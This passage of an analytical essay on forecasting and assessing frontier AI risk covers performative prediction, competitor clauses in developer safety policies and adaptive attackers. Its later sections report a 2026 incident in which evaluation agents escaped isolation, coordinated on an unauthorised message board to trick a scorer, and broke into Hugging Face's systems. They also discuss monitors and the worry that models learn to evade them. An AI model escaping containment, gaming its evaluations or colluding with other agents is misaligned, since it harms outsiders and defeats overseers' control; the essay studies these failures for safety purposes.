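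Later work has mostly tried to make retraining settle in more situations. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that slow down each update to prevent large jumps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that using data from earlier rounds as well as the latest lets retraining settle for a broader class of problems, and often faster.

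Simple averaging shows why such methods help. Suppose the forecaster publishes the midpoint between her last forecast and the risk she has just measured. In the gradual example, her forecast moves from 8% to 4.5% and then to 4.28%, so two rounds are enough. In the steeper example, it settles at 4.8%. Averaging doesn't work for the hard threshold, where no forecast matches the risk that results from publishing it. Her forecasts would end up alternating between about 5.7% and 3.3%.

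### The stable forecast and the best one

Even when repeated forecasts settle, they may settle in a bad place. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable rule from an optimal one, which has the smallest expected loss after counting its own effect on the outcomes:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

In this definition the outcomes change along with the rule. In the definition of stability, they stay as the stable rule left them.

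In the gradual example, suppose the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for an incident and 0 for none. If she publishes the self-consistent 4.27%, her expected penalty is about 0.041. If she publishes 8%, the developer restricts access, the risk falls to 1%, and her expected penalty is about 0.015. The 8% forecast is eight times the resulting risk, but it earns her a better score because restricting access prevents most of the incidents that would have added to her penalty.

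The public would also prefer the 8% forecast here, if it considers the restrictions worthwhile. But a scoring rule rewards forecasts for making the world easier to predict, not for being useful, and a forecast that scores better can be worse for the public. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecast pushes a biased coin further towards the side it favours. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast for that side is 72.2%, but the best-scoring forecast is 75%, even though it raises the coin's true chance to only 72.5%. If the favoured side were a serious incident, the scoring rule would reward the forecaster for making the incident more likely.

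This matters for AI forecasters as well as human ones. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers AI forecasters under "proper" scoring rules, which ensure that a forecaster cannot expect to score better by misreporting its belief. The usual reasoning assumes that the belief is fixed before the forecast is made. When the belief depends on the published forecast, as in the gradual example, an honest forecast may no longer earn the best expected score.

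Perdomo and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart stable and optimal rules can be, but in the gradual example that limit is 87.5 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the worst available rule, the one with the highest expected loss after counting its own effects. In another case, the stable rule stays the same however strongly people respond to predictions, while the optimal rule changes. When a forecaster's numbers settle, she knows that they match the risk they produce, but she doesn't know whether another forecast would have led to a safer release.

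Publishing an exaggerated 8% in the gradual example, for the public's good, would work only while the developer believed the forecaster. After a few years of 8% forecasts and a 1% incident rate, the developer would probably start discounting her numbers, and the formula that made the exaggeration useful would no longer hold.

### Forecasting each action separately

The strongest reply to all of this is that the forecaster should replace the single number with a conditional forecast, which gives the risk if the developer takes a stated action. In the threshold example, she would say that the risk is 8% under full release and 1% under restricted release. Both statements can be correct whatever the developer does. For the developer's rule to give a clear answer, it also needs to be reworded so that it restricts access if the risk under full release is 5% or more.

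This is much closer to what Knight meant by twofold inference. The 8% is the forecast without the precaution, and the seven-percentage-point difference is the precaution's expected effect. This also answers much of Derbyshire's argument, because recursion through the developer's own decision is a fault in how people state a forecast, and they can fix it by rewording the forecast.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place, including screening of synthetic DNA orders. If those yearly figures stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 14% with the AI ability alone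 and about 4% with the safeguards added.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach that ability before 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already reached it in the spring of 2025. The forecast of the date was wrong by about five years. That error didn't make the conditional forecasts wrong, and anyone who had read them could switch from the 0.3% estimate to the 1.5% estimate without surveying the experts again. A single ten-year forecast would have combined the date with the danger, so the early arrival would have invalidated it.

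The error should still lower our confidence in the 1.5% somewhat. People who misjudged how fast an ability would arrive may also have misjudged what it would do. An AI can do well on a test of virology questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory, and the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from AI on its main measure. The ability's early arrival also left governments less time to introduce the safeguards on which the 0.4% estimate depends. At 1.5% a year, one such epidemic would occur every 67 years on average, so nobody can check the estimate against events soon.

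Conditional forecasts are hard to check for another reason. The developer takes only one action, so only one of the forecasts ever meets the facts. Records from many developers could help, but they can mislead badly. Suppose a fifth of new models are especially dangerous, and developers can tell which ones from private tests:

| Kind of model | Share of models | Risk under full release | Risk under restricted release |
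|---|---|---|---|
| Especially dangerous | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Average of all models | 100% | 8% | 1% |

If developers restrict only the dangerous models, incidents will follow 4% of restricted releases and 2.5% of full ones. Someone comparing these rates would conclude that restrictions increase the risk, even though they greatly reduce it for both kinds of model. "The risk if the developer restricts access" can mean the risk among models that developers choose to restrict, or the risk from a particular model if its developer were made to restrict it. A decision-maker needs the second, and Perdomo and colleagues define outcomes this way, as the result of an intervention.

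### What the conditions leave out

People other than developers also read forecasts. Suppose the forecaster publishes her 8% and 1%, and thieves take the 8% as a sign that the model is worth stealing. They try harder to steal it, which raises the risk under restricted release to 2% and makes her previously accurate 1% wrong.

If she anticipates this, she can publish 2% and be right. She can also ask for a separate forecast for each reaction, such as the risk under restricted release if a rival launches a similar model, and the risk if it doesn't. With three release options and four outside groups that could each respond in one of two ways, she needs 48 forecasts. That is about as many estimates as each of SaferAI's experts made for a single cyberattack scenario. Two possible responses per group is also a crude picture of how rivals or attackers behave.

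Keeping the forecast secret would reduce some of these reactions, because thieves can't respond to a number they never see. But they could still see that the developer had given access to only 40 vetted firms, and draw conclusions from that. Secrecy would also prevent outside experts from finding mistakes in the forecast.

No list of conditions can include a reaction that nobody has thought of. In their theory of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues exclude such reactions by assuming that the same prediction always leads to the same pattern of outcomes, no matter when someone makes it. Ben-Haim argues that people keep learning, so they may respond differently to the same forecast next year. If somebody invents a tool that turns the reports of vetted firms into working attacks, the risk under restricted release will change even though the forecast and the developer's decision haven't.

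A conditional forecast, such as the 1% for restricted release, therefore includes some residual allowance for unforeseen reactions, whether or not the forecaster thought about it, and she has no good way to decide how large it should be. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the true risk under restricted release were 2% instead of 1%, the developer would still choose it over the option at 8%. If two options were at 4% and 5%, an unforeseen reaction could easily reverse the choice.

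### Decisions that change what is possible

Shackle called some decisions "crucial" experiments, and also "self-destructive" ones, because they destroy the circumstances in which they are made. In Derbyshire's account, such a decision removes some possibilities, creates new ones and alters the rest, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. For example, a person who marries a second time does so from a different starting point.

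Derbyshire applies this to Britain's delay in imposing a quarantine in early 2020. The government did order one later, but by then the virus had spread too far, and the delay had removed the option of containing the outbreak with little harm. Townsend and colleagues make a similar point about entrepreneurs, whose unexpected actions change what is possible, so nobody can list every possible outcome beforehand.

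Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, is a good test of this idea in AI. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can delete its own copy but can't recall the others.

In Shackle's terms, releasing the weights removes the possibility of withdrawing the model, monitoring its use or limiting it to vetted firms. It also creates new possibilities, such as altered versions that the developer would never have made and repairs by defenders who couldn't have paid for access. The release also changes the chance of harms already on the list.

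A forecast for the first year alone can make two options look identical when their risks differ over several years. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious incident starts at 8% whether the developer publishes the weights or offers full access through its own service. With its own service, the developer can restrict access after the first year and cut the risk to 1% a year. The chance of at least one serious incident over five years is then about 12%. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't restrict access later, so the risk stays at 8% a year and the five-year chance is about 34%.

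The 34% figure is based on a constant yearly risk, but the risk would probably change. It would fall as defenders fixed the flaws the model can find, and the marginal risk would fall further once other models could do the same things. It could also rise if people built better attack tools around the weights. The comparison still shows why a developer might give something up to keep its decision reversible.

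Shackle's idea combines uniqueness and irreversibility, though, and a release of weights clearly has only the second. It isn't unique in the way that Derbyshire's examples are, because developers have released the weights of many models, and an assessor can look at what people did with them. Those records are less informative about a model with a new and dangerous ability, but the same is true when a developer first offers such a model through its own service, where it can still reverse that decision.

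Probabilities are still useful for irreversible decisions. The developer can estimate the chance of a named harm, such as an attack on widely used server software, and compare it across the options. But an incomplete list of harms is more dangerous when the decision can't be reversed. If an unlisted harm appears while the model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can restrict access and limit the damage, but after the weights are public, only other people's defences can help.

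Publishing the weights also removes one source of recursion. In the threshold example, no forecast could be correct, because the developer reacted to whatever number the forecaster published. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access in response, so a forecast of 8% can be correct unless rivals, attackers or regulators react to it.

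## How developers, rivals, attackers and regulators change the risk they respond to

In the threshold example, only the developer reacted to the forecast, and its reaction lowered the risk. Others react too. Rivals compare safeguards, attackers look for weaknesses the developer left, defenders repair flaws, and regulators write rules that companies then take into account in their plans. Rivals are especially hard to predict because a company may respond to a competitor's carelessness by becoming less careful itself.

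### When a competitor sets the baseline

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning what the assessor counts as already existing without the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A baseline set by a competitor's model can rise with each new release, whereas one set by 2023 models stays fixed. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

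In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that a careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

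The reasoning works if every attacker already uses a rival's model that is as capable as the developer's. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack one company a year with ransomware, 5% of attacks succeed without AI help and 7% with it, and each success does $20 million of harm. The rival's model helps anyone who asks, while the developer's refuses. If all 100 groups already use the rival's model, the expected harm is $140 million a year and the developer's refusals prevent none of it.

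But suppose only 60 groups know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. The other 40 still get refusals, and the expected harm is $124 million. If the developer drops its safeguards, the expected harm rises to $140 million, so the marginal risk of dropping them is $16 million. If the two models are also good at different stages of an attack, and using both raises the success rate to 8%, the total expected harm is $160 million.

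According to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, the availability of a riskier model makes another developer's safeguards against misuse redundant only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The researchers doubt that attackers always know or can always switch, and think it unlikely that a second model adds nothing. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second company that drops its own protections still exposes its own users to that danger.

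A developer also needs facts about its competitor that it may not have. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. A developer this unsure about its own model is unlikely to be sure about a competitor's. Overrating the competitor's model and underrating its safeguards are both likely mistakes, and either would give the developer a reason to relax its own safeguards, as does commercial pressure.

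Small steps can add up as well. Suppose five companies each relax their safeguards in a way that raises the total risk by 5%, an increase each considers too small to matter. Together, they raise the total risk by 28%. If each company does this four times, the total risk grows to more than two and a half times its original level. OpenAI's conditions wouldn't clearly prevent this, because each company could honestly conclude that its own step made no meaningful difference.

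Williams, Dreksler and colleagues contrast clauses about competitors with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline gets stricter as the technology improves, whereas a clause about competitors lets the least careful company set the baseline.

Meta's framework has a related problem because it counts a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe wouldn't occur without that particular model. If two companies each release a model that would be enough for an attack, neither model is necessary, so neither is critical on this definition, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither had been released. The GovAI brief compares this to a worker who gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's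 owner could argue that its negligence changed nothing, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable. It is unclear how Meta applies its definition in practice.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The policy allowed an exception because of competitors only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

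Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

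Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises don't cover the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is where a pause would hurt Anthropic most. They also don't cover cases where Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he prefers an open change to a silent breach. Anthropic revised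 the text in April. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This is an improvement, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has strongly considered a pause.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company removes only the part of the risk which that company controls. But its argument against pausing alone also depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, and its own policy affects whether that forecast comes true. Suppose two developers would each pause if the other did. If both expect a pause, both will pause, and if both expect no pause, neither will. When one developer announces that it won't pause alone, it makes it more likely that neither will pause. The promise to match careful competitors makes a joint pause more likely, but only if those competitors can prove how careful they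 are.

An agreement would remove much of the reason for these clauses. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Companies would still need a way to verify that the others were following them.

### Attackers who choose

The ransomware example treats the number of attacks and the criminals' methods as fixed. American officials made a similar assumption about terrorists. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment of biological attacks, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had a committee review it. The assessment used event trees, which break a disaster into successive events and give each branch a probability, much as SaferAI did with the stages of a cyberattack.

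A National Academies committee's 2008 review, which includes *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, concluded that event trees alone are not enough for terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent opponents who make decisions to achieve their goals. A terrorist who finds one target well guarded may pick another. Event trees work well for a reactor, where strengthening a valve doesn't make a pump somewhere else more likely to fail.

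This can change which defence looks best. Suppose attackers can get into a company by deceiving an employee or by exploiting old software. Each route works 10% of the time, and records show that 60% of attackers use deception and 40% use old software. The company can spend its whole budget on staff training, or split it between training and new software:

| Defence | Success by deception | Success through old software | Overall, if attackers keep their habits | Overall, if attackers choose the easier route |
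|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All on training | 2% | 10% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Split | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

An assessor who treats the attackers' choice of method as random would recommend spending the whole budget on training. If all the attackers who used deception switch to old software instead, the training achieves nothing and the company should have split the budget. Splitting it is better even if just over a sixth of them switch. Jackson and colleagues suggested that rankings of defences may be more reliable than estimates of total damage, but that is true only if the attackers' reactions don't reverse the ranking.

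An assessor can put a probability on the attackers' choice in an event tree, as long as she estimates it again for each defence under consideration, which adds a lot of work. The committee objected only to using event trees on their own. Assuming instead that attackers always find the weakest point is too pessimistic for criminals who mostly repeat what worked last time.

AI developers know that attackers adapt. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard for preventing the misuse of its models for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep changing their methods. It therefore pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards and collects intelligence on what attackers are trying. Part of the assessment becomes continuous, because each test covers only the attacks in use at the time.

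### Defenders with a head start

Defenders also react to an assessment, and a restricted release is meant to let them react before attackers do. Suppose the flaw-finding model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. During the three months of restricted access, the vetted firms and maintainers repair 600 of them. By the time the developer opens access to everyone, 70% of the affected machines have installed the repairs. Attackers can still use the other 400 flaws on all affected machines, and the 600 repaired ones on 30% of them. If every flaw matters equally, 58% of the original exposure remains.

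Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. If that doubles the danger to machines that haven't installed the repair, 76% of the exposure remains. The head start has then reduced the exposure by about a quarter, although the defenders repaired 60% of the flaws. With six months, 800 repairs and 90% of machines up to date, only 36% would remain, even with the doubling. But the defenders won't get six months if a rival releases a similar model without restrictions in the fourth month.

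The repairs also change the baseline for the next model. Suppose that model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of the $5 billion attack on the world's servers. If defenders have repaired most of the flaws, the chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the flaws remain and attackers already have a good model, it might rise from 1% to 1.1%. The marginal risk is the same in both cases, but the total risk is more than five times as high in the second. If the developer reports only the marginal risk, readers can't tell whether its model seems safe because the world has become safer or because the danger is already so great that one more model hardly matters.

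### Rules that people plan around

A regulator who learns that larger models tend to be more dangerous may place extra duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to count before the model exists, whereas the model's abilities can't be measured until later. But if the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a developer could stop at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and spend the money it saved on better data, or let the finished model reason for longer before each answer, which might not count as training.

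The limit can fail even if nobody tries to avoid it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer can build an equally capable model with an eighth as much, so a model that once needed twice the limit would need only a quarter of it. The regulator could lower the limit every year, but the lower limit would also cover many harmless models whose developers had used less efficient methods.

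OpenAI keeps separate documents for the law and for its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds for computing power and covers models under the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those thresholds. Anthropic also handles definitions from laws such as California's in separate documents. Separate documents can be useful because a company's own policy may cover a dangerous model that falls below the legal threshold, but a company can change its policy far more easily than a legislature can change a law.

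How easily a developer can avoid a threshold based on ability depends on who runs the test and how. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards if a model can exploit at least 50 out of 100 test programs, and a developer's model has a true success rate of 52%. The model has a 31% chance of scoring below 50. If the developer may run the test three times with fresh programs and report whichever result it likes, the chance of getting at least one score below 50 is 67%. The developer could also lower the score by giving the testers less time or weaker tools, without breaking any rule about honesty.

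Anthropic found that its first policy, which required a comprehensive assessment at least every three months, led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. It also stopped naming particular tests in advance, partly because fixed tests could miss new dangers. There are good reasons for both changes, but they also make it harder for outsiders to establish that Anthropic has broken a promise.

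Developers can also change how they define a risk threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that steady progress gives people reason to expect the same pace to continue rather than accelerate. The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic's promises to delay cover only models that cross this threshold, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as crossing it. It publishes every change, and its board must approve each one.

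### What wide use adds

A reassuring assessment can raise the risk by leading people to rely on the model more. Suppose a company makes 10,000 software changes each month and at first has an AI model review 1,000 of them. The model misses a serious mistake in one change out of 1,000, and human reviewers catch 90% of what it misses. On average, 0.1 of these mistakes get through each month. After a good year, the company has the model review 9,000 changes, and its busy staff now catch only 20% of the misses. About 7.2 mistakes now get through each month, 72 times as many as before, even though the model's miss rate hasn't changed.

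One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. A model could therefore cross the threshold after release without any change in its abilities, if people come to rely on it more or give it more access. Anthropic expects models to meet these conditions first inside AI companies, where a model might help to train its successors and produce the evidence about their safety. If AI systems do much of the work of a risk assessment, the assessors have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

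AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or searching the internet, add another difficulty because they can copy one another. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a forbidden way to finish its task. If 1,000 agents work separately, on average one of them will use it. If any agent that finds the method tells the others and they all copy it, the average rises to 632, because there is a 63% chance that at least one agent finds it.

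### Tests that harmed outsiders

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in environments it meant to keep isolated, and had reduced their refusals to measure what they could do. The agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents from separate test runs used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

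OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. In the flaw-finding example, "holding back" meant that nobody outside the company would use the model, and a manager might have assumed that it therefore could not harm anyone outside. Kaplan and Garrick could hardly have foreseen this kind of case, but their advice to analyse the risks of inaction also applies to a decision to hold back a model.

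OpenAI had relied on the isolated environment, which it had tested beforehand, to make up for the safeguards it had removed. Its monitoring system, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the usual ChatGPT instructions and software.

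Suppose an agent with the usual protections would attack outside systems once in 10,000 runs, and an agent without them once in 100. Over 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one attack is about 11% with the protections and practically 100% without them. Yet developers sometimes have to turn protections off for testing. If a model refuses to attack, the test measures its refusals rather than its ability to attack, and an attacker who gets around those refusals can use the ability that nobody measured. Assessors therefore sometimes have to increase a danger temporarily to find out how large it is, which makes the test environment part of the risk.

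The test also provoked the behaviour. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Difficult tasks, which are useful for finding the upper limit of a model's ability, produced most of the trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

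Some of these findings have independent support. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days without payment from the company. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or planned repairs, so OpenAI is the only source for the hundredfold figure.

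Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. If that is correct, models had already harmed outsiders during testing about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic had recognised it.

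### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated the research model behind the attack and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and early evidence about Astra as reasons. Astra was then in development and had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An assessment and an accident therefore both contributed to the pause, and no one can say how long it would have lasted with only one of them.

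OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had also stopped relying on isolation alone, was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

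The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power. On the same hardware, a 100-day training run would take about 120 days. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models saves that time. Pressure of this kind led companies to write clauses about competitors.

There is some evidence that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack with its expanded system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what happened in July, so they should be good at recognising that attack. A new incident in September is a better test. A model in training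 reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. The incident also shows that isolation failed again two months after the attack.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This should reduce the behaviour seen in July, but it could also teach a model to avoid whatever the monitors detect. METR has a similar worry about a future model with fewer visible faults. If the number of alerts then fell, nobody could tell from that alone whether the model was misbehaving less or evading the monitors.

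### Unknown, or known and neglected?

Some of what went wrong in July involved hidden knowledge in Derbyshire's sense, because the agents used existing software flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. But an assessor could list the scenario "a model gets out of its test environment and damages someone else's systems" without knowing the particular flaw. The general danger was imaginable, since OpenAI isolated its tests because models might do things that shouldn't affect the outside world.

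OpenAI also knew that models cheat. It points to an example from about ten years earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same rewards and never finished the race. An assessor might have rated cheating as very likely but listed the consequence as "the score is worthless." The assessor would then have been about right on the probability but badly wrong about the damage.

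The cooperation between agents more plausibly counts as an unknown possibility. Hundreds of agents from separate test runs divided up the work and gave each other instructions, and probably nobody had listed such a scenario. But there were signs in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or see how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed after repairs, and the attack followed within days.

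OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of risk, but the 2025 version dropped the explicit mention. That change is at most a partial explanation for the attack. Keeping the category might have made somebody responsible for following up odd observations like the one in May, but it would not have helped them interpret the observation, and the company already had enough information to investigate.

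The July attack looks mostly like a known danger that OpenAI gave too little weight, made much worse by a form of cooperation it hadn't foreseen. Anthropic's breaches fit that reading too, because an event that has already happened is no longer an unknown possibility, even if nobody has read the records. If assessors had given each large evaluation a 1% chance of harming an outsider, and the company ran 50 of them a year, the chance of at least one such incident would have been about 39% a year. That is high enough to justify monitoring even the tests that everyone considered safe.

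## Ways to find harms before they happen

Probably nobody at OpenAI had listed the way its agents would cooperate in July 2026. Assessors can't list every possible harm, but they can list more of them. Planners have long done this by inventing detailed stories about the future, and AI developers can also use models to search for failures. Once someone has described a harm, it no longer belongs to the residual category of "anything else", and people can start to prepare for it.

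### Building scenarios from extremes

The oil company Shell popularized scenario planning in business. In the 1970s and 1980s, its planners avoided probabilities because they didn't think anyone could list every possible outcome for the distant future.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) sets out the eight stages of Intuitive Logics, the usual version of the method. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model tries it. The assessors first choose a question, such as how much harm the model could do over two years. They then list forces that could affect the answer, such as the number of volunteer maintainers and rival companies' plans. In the third stage, they arrange these forces into cause-and-effect diagrams, each ending in a single outcome. One diagram might end in the time it takes to repair a flaw, and another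 in the time until a rival releases a similar model without restrictions.

In the fourth stage the assessors give each outcome two extreme values. Say that repairs take 2 days or 200, and that the rival's model arrives after 1 month or 24. The assessors then rank the diagrams by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much those outcomes matter. The top two form a grid with four squares. In the last two stages the assessors make notes for each square and turn them into a story:

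| | Repairs take 2 days | Repairs take 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival model after 1 month** | Maintainers rush out repairs without checking them, and one repair breaks hospital systems | Attackers use flaws that defenders have known about for months |
| **Rival model after 24 months** | Companies stop employing people who can find flaws, and then the model goes down for a week | A long list of unrepaired flaws builds up, and somebody steals it |

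When the assessors first considered a restricted release, only a reviewer noticed that the list of flaws could be stolen. Here the assessors find this harm themselves, because they see that repairs take 200 days and ask where the details of the flaws are kept in the meantime.

The method also discards most of the possible combinations. Ten forces with two values each would give 1,024 combinations, and a grid of two forces keeps four. The assessors choose the two forces from those they already consider uncertain and important, so a force that nobody takes seriously is left out.

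### Asking for surprising values

The standard instruction for the fourth stage is to identify "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. Derbyshire and his co-authors suspected that the word "plausible" leads people to choose outcomes that resemble the past, because people judge plausibility against what they already know. They tested this in a controlled experiment.

The 264 participants all had a degree or an equivalent qualification and took part online. After a short training session, they studied diagrams about Covid-19 deaths in England and British house prices. They also saw the figures for August 2021: 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. The researchers then asked them for a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the median price in August 2022. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones.

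The people asked for surprising values gave wider ranges. For house prices, the average gap between their high and low values was £174,000 with a simple diagram and £213,000 with a complex one. In the "plausible" group the gaps were £100,000 and £83,000, and in the "probable" group £66,000 and £85,000. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large:

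| Comparison of ranges | House prices | Covid-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising against plausible | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Surprising against probable | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Plausible against probable | 0.27 | 0.19 (not significant) |

The result for deaths is weaker than it looks in the table. With the simple diagram, ranges in the "surprising" group averaged about 39,900 deaths, but the standard deviation was about 124,300, so a few enormous answers must have raised the average. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one (10,120 deaths compared with 10,739). The reported significance levels also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test of "surprising" against "plausible" for deaths would narrowly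 miss the usual 5% level.

More extreme values aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers measured how far apart people's values were but didn't compare them with what later happened. Someone who predicts a house price between £1 and £1 billion will be right, but nobody can use the prediction. The researchers also chose the outcomes beforehand, so the experiment shows that one word can lead people to give more extreme values for a known harm, but not that it helps them think of a new one.

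Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't experts and worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise can take a group several days. Still, changing one word takes no extra effort. If the change led the developer's assessors to consider repairs that take two years instead of 200 days, they would at least have to consider a much longer list of unrepaired flaws.

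### Dark speculation

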